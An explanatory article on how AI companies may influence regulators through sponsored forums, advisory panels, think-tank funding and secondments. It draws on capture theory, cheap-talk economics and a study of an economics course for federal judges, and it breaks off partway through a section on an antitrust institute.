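# How industry-convened policy forums and conferences shape regulatory consensus on AI

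## What industry-convened forums are and what counts as regulatory capture

An industry-convened forum is a policy meeting organised, hosted or paid for by regulated companies, or by bodies funded mainly by those companies. In artificial intelligence (AI), these forums bring the firms that build AI systems together with the legislators, ministers and civil servants who write rules for them. They are part of a wider set of contacts that includes seats on advisory panels, grants to think tanks and externally funded government posts. Defenders of these contacts argue that officials cannot regulate a technology they do not understand, while critics speak of regulatory capture, which roughly means that policy serves an industry at the public's expense because the industry pushed it that way.

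Few forums end in a vote, but they can produce a regulatory consensus, which is a view shared by officials in several agencies or countries about which problems need rules and which rules are reasonable. Such a consensus may be right or wrong, and companies may have had a large part in forming it or none.

### The parts of a forum

The Hill & Valley Forum met in Washington on 24 March 2026. Its convenor (the body that issues the invitations, runs the meeting and usually shapes the agenda) was the Hill & Valley Forum Foundation, according to the event's home page, *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley*. Guests came by invitation only, and ArcaMax put their number at more than 1,000. Before the event, Axios' *OpenAI and Palantir execs to headline Hill & Valley Forum* (2026) listed speakers including Brad Lightcap of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of the data-analysis company Palantir and Cristiano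 Amon of the chipmaker Qualcomm. Trump administration officials were also asking the organisers for speaking slots, so government was seeking contact with industry as well as the reverse.

A press release from the Hill & Valley Forum listed an agenda that ranged from critical minerals to a session called "Winning the AI Race". That title frames AI policy as a contest between countries, which gives speed more prominence than concerns such as harm to consumers. Still, ArcaMax reported that lawmakers at the forum and at other events that week acknowledged growing public worry about AI. The organisers announced a livestream, which makes the speeches public, but they also planned a dinner, where conversation rarely leaves a record.

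The Hill and Valley forum began as an idea for a get-together of 40 people at four tables, according to Axios' *Why Hill and Valley is defense tech's "Rosetta Stone"* (2025). By July 2025 it was co-hosting an AI summit with President Trump as the main speaker. Evidence of what the forum has produced comes mostly from its organisers. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told The Washington Times (2024) that the first two gatherings had led to draft legislation in Congress and meetings at the White House. But organisers have reason to credit their own event, and draft legislation may never become law.

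The last part, the funder, is often the hardest to identify. A foundation can draw on companies, investors, private donors or ticket sales, and its name does not reveal which. Two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, run the Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence, which brings senior officials from seven governments into regular contact with experts from industry, universities and civil society. In its public description of the forum, Brookings gives the leaders, history and purpose but no funder. Unless industry money turns out to sustain it, the forum does not count as industry-convened, though companies take part.

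The convenor's influence on the agenda is easier to see here. Before the dialogue of 23 July 2026, participants received a background briefing, which Brookings later published as *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The summaries Brookings publishes afterwards report what "participants" discussed without attributing opinions to anyone by name. Many policy meetings do the same under the Chatham House Rule, which allows those present to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. The rule lets officials think aloud, but it also prevents outsiders from tracing an idea to the company that raised it.

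### Four channels beside lobbying

The first of four channels is forums and conferences, along with the travel that sponsors pay for. The second is panels: advisory committees, standards committees and legislators' working groups that company staff sit on or companies help to run. The third is funding for think tanks and policy research. For example, Google has a Digital Futures Project supported by its charitable arm, Google.org, and Google's *A Collaborative Approach to AI Governance* presents the project's work on regulation. The fourth is secondments, which are temporary government postings for people whose employer or another outside body keeps paying their salary, or who will return to that employer.

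Registered lobbying and election spending are distinct from industry-convened forums and are included here only for comparison. Registered lobbyists in the United States file reports that identify their clients and the subjects they lobby on, while election spending goes to campaigns. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists. That figure includes people who lobbied on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and it counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same as one who worked on little else.

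The four channels leave fewer and more scattered records than lobbying does. For instance, private sponsors who offer to pay for a trip by a member of the U.S. House of Representatives complete the *Primary Trip Sponsor Form*, which goes to the chamber's ethics committee and is separate from the lobbying register. These channels therefore differ from lobbying in form and disclosure, but not necessarily in purpose. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of industry influence on American AI policy, groups lobbying, private meetings and speaking events as "advocacy" because in all of them a company addresses policymakers directly.

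### Who makes AI rules, and why they need companies

No single American body regulates AI. Congress passes statutes, often broad ones, and federal agencies turn them into specific rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider those comments before it issues the final version. The paper identifies 40 official requests for comment, spread over 10 agencies, that dealt closely with AI and led to some government response. Tanglis and O'Grady judge that Congress itself had done little by early 2026. Several states have passed their own AI laws, and a presidential order of December 2025 is meant to stop states from regulating the technology.

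An agency opens a proposed rule to public comment after drafting the text. A conference or panel can reach officials a year earlier, while they are still deciding whether there is a problem.

In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend and adopt them. They adopted the AI Act, a general law on AI, in 2024. The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that make general-purpose models, and national authorities oversee most other uses. European standards bodies write the technical standards that translate many of the Act's requirements into criteria engineers can check. Companies therefore have reason to seek contact with each of these bodies long after the vote on the law.

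The United Kingdom relies mainly on its existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and medicines, and each applies its own laws to AI. Ministers set the general policy. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models but has no regulatory powers. Parliament can also convene officials and companies itself. UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists a House of Commons committee hearing on 13 October 2026 with four researchers and safety specialists, followed by policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and then the Institute's director and two senior civil servants. A private forum might well have invited the same companies and officials, but here elected members chose the witnesses and questioned them in public.

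Officials in all three places know less about a company's AI systems than the company does, a gap called information asymmetry. The company trained the model, tested it before release and sees how customers use it. Tran and colleagues point out that regulators rely heavily on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce, and Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable for that reason. A government that refused all contact would write its rules without much of the information it needs, so meetings between officials and companies are not enough to show that something has gone wrong.

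### Capture that builds rules and capture that wears them away

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that runs against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad rule written without industry involvement is therefore not capture, and neither is a rule that benefits the public, even if a company persuaded officials to adopt it and profits from it. Outcomes that run against the public interest can include exceptions for favoured firms and an agency's lack of money for enforcement, as well as the wording of rules.

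This is broader than what most people in AI debates mean by the term. They usually have in mind an idea that goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his famous article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". That 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Only the state has the power to coerce, and an industry can use that power to get cash subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers) and fix prices. A cash subsidy would attract new firms to share it, while a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms. Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power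 would try to control entry, and he pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler also tried to measure the effect. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and the railways wanted tight limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. Stigler found that limits for four-wheel trucks were looser in states where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less), and where a larger share of roads had a good surface. Together these three factors explained about half the variation among 48 states.

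The AI version of this would be a licence that only established developers can afford. In the opposite case, which Carpenter and Moss (2014) call corrosive capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, firms make rules or their enforcement weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. They note that most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has concerned this kind. One of their examples is a series of rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal banking regulators exempted the lenders they supervised from state mortgage laws. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed about AI also worried mostly about weak or missing rules.

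Together, the two accounts can make any corporate position look suspicious. On Stigler's account, a company that asks for licensing wants to shut out rivals, and on the other, a company that opposes licensing wants to escape control. A company's position on licensing is therefore poor evidence of capture.

Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new scheme, and weak when industry influence has reduced a rule's benefits but left it better than nothing. Stigler and many of his followers saw capture as a reason to deregulate. But if most capture is weak, as Carpenter and Moss suspect, abolishing the rule would usually leave the public worse off. Where capture is corrosive, meaning that the industry sought weaker regulation, abolishing the rule would also give the industry what it wanted.

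### What a claim of capture must show

Stigler argued that researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from who gains and who loses, because "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, rejects this because a rule can match an industry's wishes without the industry having captured the regulator. His chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, in the book with Moss, gives other explanations for the match. Officials may be representing people they ought to represent, they may have good reasons to weigh some features of firms more heavily than others, or the public's interest and the industry's may coincide. The truck study is open to this objection because long rail hauls are typical of large, thinly settled states, which may have allowed heavy trucks for reasons unrelated to what the railways wanted.

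Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

1. a stated account of the public interest, definite enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action by the industry, with the intention of bringing about the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Motive and opportunity are not enough to establish the third requirement. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard a son quarrel with his father days before the father's death. The police should investigate the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone. A minister's presence at a sponsored dinner is evidence of about the same weight. Invitations, payments, circulated drafts and the dates on which an official text changed would be stronger evidence. Their test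 is stricter here than that of Wei and colleagues, whose definition requires influence but does not mention intent.

The first requirement causes the most trouble because anyone claiming capture needs some idea of what policy would have looked like without capture, as Engstrom (2013) stressed, and people disagree about that for ordinary political reasons. In an essay republished by ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one workable yardstick, the purposes that a legislature has written into statute. European officials can be judged against the text of the AI Act, but the American federal government has no general AI statute, so a critic there has to find a definition of the public interest elsewhere and defend it.

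In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Philip Wallach calls the definition exceptionally demanding and doubts that anyone can meet it. He points to a footnote in which the editors name the Civil Aeronautics Board as the closest American case but add that even there proof "remains elusive". The editors accept that their test may miss real capture, but they think false diagnoses are far more common. Presuming capture whenever an agency keeps adopting what companies propose would identify more cases, but it would also wrongly include regulators who agreed with a company because the company was right.

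The history of radio supports the stricter course. Capture theorists long treated the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum as a favour to existing broadcasters. David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the records for a chapter that Wallach summarises. They found that engineers, set manufacturers and amateurs all opposed expansion, while broadcasters were split and included some of its strongest supporters. Wallach also complains that critics who allege capture can avoid explaining why a policy is bad for the public. The first requirement, though awkward, makes them explain. If a critic can document a company's actions and a matching change in the text of a rule, but cannot defend an account of the public interest, the evidence establishes influence and leaves the question of capture open.

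## How contact with companies can inform a regulator or limit the questions it asks

Officials who meet AI companies may learn something about a question they were already asking, such as how often a model helps its users write malicious software. The meetings may also change which questions they ask. Economists have a precise model of what an official can learn from an adviser with an interest in the answer. Research on how contact changes officials' questions comes from political science, law and the study of organisations. It is less precise, partly because it is hard to observe questions that officials never asked.

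### How much a biased adviser can credibly tell

In the Crawford-Sobel model (*Strategic Information Transmission*, 1982), a well-informed party sends a message to a less informed one, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because sending one does not itself make the sender worse off and the receiver cannot check it.

Suppose a regulator must decide how permissive to make the rule for an AI product, on a scale from 0 (a ban) to 1 (no restrictions). The best level for the public, t, depends on how dangerous the product is. The company knows t, while the regulator knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the regulator chooses the level a, it loses (a − t)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The company also wants a stricter rule for a more dangerous product, but it prefers a level higher than t by a fixed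 amount b, its bias, and so it loses (a − t − b)². Both sides know b.

The regulator cannot learn t just by asking the company. If it believed any number it was given, the company would report t + b and get its favourite rule. If the regulator foresaw this and subtracted b from every report, the company would add 2b instead. Each further correction would lead the company to exaggerate more, so the regulator cannot rely on an exact figure.

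A regulator can rely on a vague statement from a company. Suppose the company can only call its product "dangerous" or "safe", and the regulator responds to each word by setting the rule at the midpoint of the values that word covers, which is the best guess when all those values are equally likely. The company can then no longer loosen the rule slightly, because it can only choose between the stricter rule and the looser one. If the product is dangerous, the looser rule would be looser than even the company wants, so the company tells the truth, though in less detail than it could.

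The border between two words has to fall in a particular place. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes for an economics course at MIT, derives it from a single condition: a company whose product lies exactly on the border must not care which word it uses. Otherwise companies with products just to one side of the border would gain by using the wrong word. Take two neighbouring ranges, one from p to x and the other from x to q. The regulator's answers are (p + x)/2 and (x + q)/2. At the border the company's favourite level is x + b, and because its losses grow equally in both directions, it is indifferent when x + b lies halfway between the two answers:

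x + b = (p + 2x + q) / 4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

q − x = (x − p) + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The company would like the regulator to believe that t is high, so its messages become vaguer as they become more favourable to the company. The regulator can estimate t more precisely from a warning that the product is very dangerous than from an assurance that it is fairly safe.

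The lengths of the ranges must add up to 1. If the lowest range has length L, then N ranges have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b. Since L must be greater than zero, the company can send N distinct messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With b = 0.05, three messages give 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, and four give 1.2, which is above it. The company can therefore choose among at most three messages. The lowest range has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or 2/15, and the next two have lengths 5/15 and 8/15, so the cut points are 2/15 and 7/15. The regulator answers the three messages with 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15.

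Advice from a company with a known bias of one-twentieth of the scale can remove about four-fifths of the regulator's expected loss. When t is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range and the regulator picks the middle, its average loss is the square of the range's length divided by 12. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to score advice in *Truthful AI Advisors*. Weighting each range's loss by the range's probability, which equals its length, gives an expected loss of 0.016. With no advice, the regulator would choose 1/2 and expect to lose 1/12, or 0.083.

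| Company's bias (b) | Distinct messages it can credibly send | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, work through the case where the company and the regulator differ by b = 0.10 and a single cut point, at 0.3, divides the scale into two ranges. If b were 0.25, the lower range would shrink to nothing, and the company would send the same message whatever the truth was. Two sides could reasonably differ by a quarter of the scale. They would still agree that dangerous products need stricter rules, but the company could say nothing that a sensible regulator would act on.

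The company's expected loss is the regulator's plus b², so the company would also be better off if the regulator could believe more of what it said. Even a strongly biased company therefore has a reason to look for ways to make its statements credible.

These figures describe the most informative outcome. At every level of bias there is another stable outcome, in which the regulator ignores the company and the company, knowing this, says nothing useful. However, Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that people in laboratory experiments often reveal more than the theory predicts. When they gave the adviser's part to eight language models, the models mostly stated t + b outright, and a receiver who knows b can subtract it to recover t. Regulators seldom know b. A company's bias on safety testing may differ from its bias on copyright, and it would like officials to think both are small.

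### Rival advisers, checkable evidence and free labour

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyzes a decision maker who hears two experts in turn. Consulting the second expert brings no benefit if both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed. In that case, a round of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. The number of companies at a forum is therefore a poor guide to how much officials learn there, because they learn about as much from one developer who wants looser testing rules as from ten.

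Developers disagree on some subjects. A company that publishes the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained system) and a company that sells access to a private model may want opposite rules on open publication. An official may learn a good deal from hearing both companies on that subject, but very little from hearing them on legal liability, where their interests may be similar.

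A company can withhold evidence that officials can check, but it cannot fake it. Suppose a company has run a test that scores its model's danger from 1 to 10, and the regulator knows about the test. If the company does not disclose the score, a sceptical regulator assumes it is a 10, so a company with any lower score does better to disclose it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision maker who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competing advisers. A naive or poorly informed decision maker cannot generally rely on competition among advisers to reveal the whole truth, but does better if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

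According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, the condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, some party with the evidence wants it known. That condition often fails in AI. A consumer group might want officials to know that a model is dangerous, but the developer may be the only one who has tested it. Scepticism also helps a regulator only with facts it knows to ask about, since officials who have never heard of a test have no reason to be suspicious when a company doesn't mention it.

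A government can build its own expertise, as the United Kingdom has done with its AI Security Institute, and use it to test some of what companies say. But the companies' unsupported statements may then become less informative. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the receiver in the Crawford-Sobel model an independent but imperfect source of information and found that the expert might then convey less. Government testing can still be worthwhile, but this loss may offset some of what officials learn from it.

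Companies are also more credible on some subjects than on others. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a customer will buy at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale, so it cannot credibly call both goods excellent. It can credibly say which is better, because it gains nothing by lying about that. This advice raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds and also leaves the customer better off. Similarly, a developer that must undergo one of two safety tests, and does not mind which, can credibly tell a regulator which would find more faults. Its opinion on whether it needs testing at all is much less credible. Officials who notice where companies are most helpful may come to spend their meetings on methods and leave aside whether the rule's aims are right.

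*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that legislators lack time more often than information, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that officials lack information. Earlier research on the American Congress found that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they are trying to change minds with arguments or money. The paper suggests that lobbyists are subsidising their allies with research, political intelligence and labour, which lets those allies do more of what they already wanted to do. This would also explain why public-interest groups with no campaign money still get meetings, since they too provide work that legislators can use.

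Suppose a legislator divides ten working days equally between AI-assisted fraud and permits for data centres. An industry group then offers to match each day she spends on permits with a day's drafting and research by its own staff. Even if her views and timetable stay the same, she now gets ten days' work done on permits and five on fraud. She might use the help to free some time for fraud, but she also has a reason to spend more days on permits, because each one now achieves twice as much.

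The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig sees corruption in such help, even though nobody takes a bribe. In a summary by the journalist Matt Yglesias, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), the help is available for some causes and not others, and legislators who depend on it drift towards the parts of their own programme that wealthy interests also support. If that is right, a sponsored forum may have an effect even when the guests already agree with the sponsor, because they may leave with a draft bill and the means to work on it.

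### How questions drop out before anyone decides them

In the Crawford-Sobel model, the regulator knows from the start that it must choose a level of permissiveness and needs to learn t, the company's private information. The company cannot change which questions the regulator asks. If the regulator is asking whether an AI system could help someone build a weapon, no message from the company will lead it to ask how the same system affects children who use it for companionship.

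Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz complained in 1962 that political scientists were making the same omission. Researchers who wanted to know who held power in a city looked at who won disputed decisions. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz replied that people also have power if they can confine politics to questions that do not threaten them. They gave the example of a discontented professor who resolves to attack a policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. Anyone who reads the minutes will conclude that the faculty agreed. Their paper is the classic account of agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and options people discuss.

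Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that the powerful can shape what people want and believe, so that they never form a grievance like the professor's.

One of the best-known pieces of evidence is Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted controls in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept pollution off the town's agenda for years, with very little open lobbying. But the people of Gary may have cared more about steel jobs than about clean air, and comparing two towns cannot rule that out. Lukes's version is harder still to test, because it requires a view of what people would want if nobody had influenced them.

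Agenda-setting was also the form of industry influence that AI policy specialists mentioned most in interviews by Wei and colleagues. Of the 17 interviewed, 15 described it and 13 described direct advocacy. They said companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others, and set the default standards and measurements. These are informed impressions, most useful as a guide to what to investigate, and they do not establish how often the steering succeeds.

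Hall and Deardorff raise a good objection to theories of this kind. They accept that lobbyists try to frame issues, but argue that nobody has given clear predictions about why one lobbyist's frame would hold when opponents can offer another. The most likely answer is that a frame holds where opponents are absent or where officials know too little to think of an alternative, in which case who is invited to a forum would matter as much as what is said there.

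### Too much information, and the company officials keep

Opponents can also fail to take part even when they are present. The American law professor Wendy Wagner described in 2010 how this can happen in federal rulemaking. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) summarises her argument that, because agencies must consider every comment, interest groups can overwhelm them with complex material and get favourable rules as a result. Wagner calls this information capture. Small organisations may not have the staff to read the material, let alone answer it, so the agency ends up hearing mostly from those who produced it, even if its officials act in good faith.

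Wei and colleagues distinguish this overload from what they call information management, in which companies choose what to share, hold things back or mislead. Overload is mainly a problem in written consultations, where companies can send officials large volumes of documents. The risk at a forum is selective sharing. A company can show an impressive demonstration and leave out the test that went badly, and the officials present have little chance to notice.

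The side that sends more comments does not always persuade the regulator. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, proposed two rules that would override more state law. It received more than 2,700 comment letters. According to Kwak, the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the rules, and opponents outnumbered supporters in every category of respondent except one part of the banking industry. The agency changed some details but kept the core of its proposal.

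Kwak, an American law professor, thinks that how officials form their beliefs partly explains such decisions. Theories of capture usually assume that a regulator either pursues material gain, such as a better-paid job in the industry, or follows a considered view of the public interest. Kwak adds influences that have little to do with either, which he calls cultural capture. ProMarket reproduces his description of three such influences. Regulators more readily adopt positions from people they see as members of their own group (identity), defer to people they regard as their superiors "in social, economic, intellectual or other terms" (status), and lean towards the views of people in their social networks (relationships).

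AI forums create opportunities for all three kinds of influence. An official who trained as an engineer may feel more at home among engineers than among trade unionists. A Nobel laureate or a famous founder will be heard respectfully on economics or education, even though they may know no more about the subject than anyone else. Repeated invitations to the same dinners turn contacts into friends. In an interview that Kwak quotes, the economist Joseph Stiglitz said of financial regulators that "mindsets can be shaped by people you associate with".

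The evidence from finance is suggestive, but Kwak does not claim to have proved the case. Before the crisis that began in 2007, American banking agencies loosened many restrictions, often over strong objections. But he warns that bad results do not prove that a policy was unreasonable when officials chose it, and that several of these policies had plausible economic arguments behind them. Writing about the chapter in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he said it had been hard to tell cultural capture from "plain old ideology". An official who had long believed in free markets could favor deregulation without being friends with bankers. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that data on officials' social lives are hard to find.

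A study could overcome this difficulty by comparing officials who saw the same evidence but had different professional contacts, or by following the same officials before and after their contact with companies.

### Conferences that settle a field's categories

Research on organisations suggests that conferences matter even when nobody there is trying to influence a rule. In 2008, Joseph Lampel and Alan Meyer used the term "field-configuring events" for trade shows, professional gatherings, technology contests and award ceremonies that shape how a profession or industry develops. For a few hours or days, people who seldom meet hear the same speeches, talk between sessions, and see who sits on the stage and who sits at the back. In doing so, they work out together what the field is about, and they leave with reputations and contacts.

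The effect should be strongest in a young field, where people have not yet agreed on the names of things. For example, in the early years of cochlear implants, which the management scholar Raghu Garud has studied, rival makers disagreed about the standard by which doctors and regulators should judge the devices. One camp put safety first, which favoured a simpler implant, and the other stressed how well users could understand speech. They argued over this partly at conferences, and the choice of standard would largely determine which device was judged better.

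AI policy has many categories of this kind. Officials who talk of "frontier AI" have already singled out the few most advanced models and the few companies that build them, while officials who talk of "automated decisions" are thinking about banks, employers and welfare offices. Both terms describe something real, but the audience of a conference series that uses only one of them will learn to look for some harms more than others. An event can configure a field badly without anyone intending it, and this would not count as capture under the stricter definition, which requires intent.

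### Shared understanding that regulators need

An agreed vocabulary does not always harm the public. In the early 1990s, the political scientist Peter Haas wrote about epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who advise governments on a subject. Their members share some values, beliefs about cause and effect, and standards for judging whether a claim is true, and they want their knowledge put to use. Haas's best-known case is the effort to clean up the Mediterranean. Governments were at first concerned only with oil from ships. A small group of like-minded ecologists, some working inside those governments and others with the United Nations, helped to widen the agenda to include pollution from factories, farms and cities on land.

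Haas also explained how an epistemic community differs from an interest group. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about cause and effect, while an interest group would look for a different argument. That test is hard to apply to AI, because many of the leading experts work for the companies or hold shares in them. The same person can act as a member of either group at different times, and an official at a conference may not know in which role that person is speaking.

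Julia Black, a British legal scholar, argued in *Regulatory Conversations* (2002) that the words of a rule never settle every case to which it might apply. If a law requires "appropriate" security for an AI model, for example, reasonable engineers will disagree about what that means. Regulators, companies and others therefore have to talk until they understand the rule in roughly the same way, and they have to keep talking as the technology changes. If a regulator refused, honest companies would not know how to follow the rule, and it would be easier for dishonest ones to interpret it in their own favor.

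Conversations between a regulator and companies about what a law means are less dangerous when the legislature has already set the law's purpose than when the participants are still deciding it, because anyone can compare the agreed meaning with a set purpose. The danger also grows as the conversations continue, because newcomers have to learn the language the participants use before anyone will listen to them, and by then the longtime participants may consider the main questions settled.

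### Signs to look for in a case

Agendas, guest lists, drafts and official documents can help an outsider tell whether a particular contact with companies informed officials or narrowed their view. None of the signs below is conclusive on its own, and signs from the same forum sometimes conflict.

1. Opposed advisers. Officials learn more if someone with the opposite interest addresses them too and gets a chance to reply. Several companies that want the same thing count as one adviser. So does a panel with a single critic whom nobody has given time to read the documents.

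2. Claims that others can check. Test data, a description of the method and access to the model all allow someone outside the company to find a mistake. If officials repeat a company's assurance and cannot say what it rests on, the contact has told them what the company wants and perhaps little else.

3. Admissions against interest. A company that reports a fault in its own product, or supports a rule that will cost it money, is more believable than one that reports only good news. The cost has to be real, though, which it may not be if the rule also keeps out smaller rivals.

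4. The list of problems before and after. This is the most direct sign, and it needs an official document from before the contact, such as a consultation paper or a committee's terms of reference. Officials who drop a problem and cite evidence that it was minor have probably learned something. If a problem disappears from later papers and nobody gives a reason, narrowing is the likelier explanation, especially when the companies at the table had most to lose from attention to it.

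5. Timing. Companies have most scope to narrow the debate before anyone has defined the problem. Early contact is less worrying if critics had it too.

6. The direction of free labour. Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests asking who supplied the research and the drafting, and whether officials could get similar help on subjects in which no company takes an interest. The help may be accurate in every detail and still decide how an office spends its year.

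7. What happens when the evidence changes. Officials who share a view with industry because the facts support it should revise it when the facts turn against it. A view that survives one contrary finding after another, or a definition that outsiders can never get anyone to reopen, probably rests on loyalty or habit.

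## Sponsored conferences, seminars and trips

At a typical sponsored event, a company pays the convenor for seats or a speaking slot, and officials attend free. Any effect on policy comes later, when the officials return to work with new contacts and perhaps new ways of describing a problem. Journalists can often document the payment and the guest list, but the effect on policy is much harder to measure. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) is the strongest attempt to measure such an effect, but it concerns American judges and does not cover AI.

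### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

Henry Manne, an early promoter of economics in law, started the Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976. It ran until 1998 and gave sitting judges two weeks of classes on subjects such as supply and demand, property rights and basic statistics. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had taken the course. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. Manne recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each, with a pitch that relied heavily on antitrust law, and all eleven paid. The institute paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel and invited their families too.

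Ash and colleagues linked attendance records to about 200,000 appeal-court cases and a million criminal sentences. They compared each judge with colleagues on the same court who took the course in a different year, because judges who never took it were already ruling differently from those who did, and changing at different rates, before anyone attended. Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, and for about a decade he had more applicants than places, so the year a judge got in was partly luck. Courts also assign cases largely at random, so judges who had just taken the course did not receive a different mix of cases.

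After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. The researchers scored each appeal-court opinion by how similar its wording was to a list of terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". Scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations in the years after attendance, and by about half a standard deviation before 1987, when the ideas were less familiar. The judges did not use more statistical language, so they seem to have picked up the concepts of economics more than its methods.

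Their decisions also changed. Appeal judges became 16 or 17 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal agencies that regulate labour and the environment, which law-and-economics scholars often criticised. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was smaller for drug crimes and could have been due to chance. Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, usually began by arguing for legalising drugs, which may have influenced some judges.

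The finding about agencies is less certain than its size suggests. Judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they attended. This earlier shift disappears under several reasonable adjustments, but Ash and colleagues concede that some judges may have signed up when they were already turning against regulators. The result also doesn't hold when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases. Because every judge in the comparison eventually took the course, the design can only detect effects over a few years.

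The evidence is weakest on antitrust, the subject Manne had stressed to his donors. An earlier version of the study, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022), reported that judges came to favour laxer enforcement. The abstract published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), leaves this out. The accepted manuscript describes mostly noisy and null estimates from only about 100 cases, so it is still unclear whether the companies got the result they paid for.

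The course appeared balanced. Paul Samuelson and other economists well to Friedman's left also taught on it, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, praised it warmly. George Priest, a regular instructor, thought it was less balanced than the list of names implied, because Manne gave the liberals safe topics: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." Ash and colleagues argue that judges would have seen through obvious bias, and that economists were persuasive because they had academic reputations to protect. They draw on a model by Gentzkow and Kamenica in which an adviser must report whatever the analysis shows, as academic norms may require of an economist. Because of this commitment, the adviser can sometimes persuade even a listener who knows about the adviser's bias. If Ash and colleagues are right, the most influential sponsored events may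 be the ones with the most respectable teaching.

None of this shows that the judges ruled worse. Michael Baye and Joshua Wright found in 2011 that parties were less likely to appeal the antitrust decisions of judges with economics training, which could mean that those decisions were better. Ash and colleagues say that whether the changes were good depends on one's view of law and economics. They have strong evidence of influence but leave open whether it harmed the public, which any claim of capture would have to show.

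It is uncertain how much of this applies to people who write AI rules. Federal judges serve for life and decide alone or in panels of three, so a judge who changes her mind can rule differently the next week. A civil servant drafting AI guidance works in a team, answers to ministers and has to consult. The judges also had two weeks of classes, far more than most conferences offer. But officials new to AI may have fewer settled views to overcome than an experienced judge has about the law. The closest parallel that Ash and colleagues cite is a study of American utility regulators, who set prices more in line with standard finance theory after a training programme. The 16-point figure is not a forecast for AI regulators, but experienced officials with secure jobs did change how they decided after a short course, with no inducement beyond the course and the hotel.

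### A seminar for competition officials

Manne's centre eventually settled at George Mason University's law school in Virginia. The law school also houses the Global Antitrust Institute, which teaches competition law and economics to judges and officials from around the world. In July 2020 the *New York Times* reported that technology companies, including Google, Amazon and Qualcomm, supplied much of the institute's funding. Competition law is one of the main tools governments have against firms of that size.

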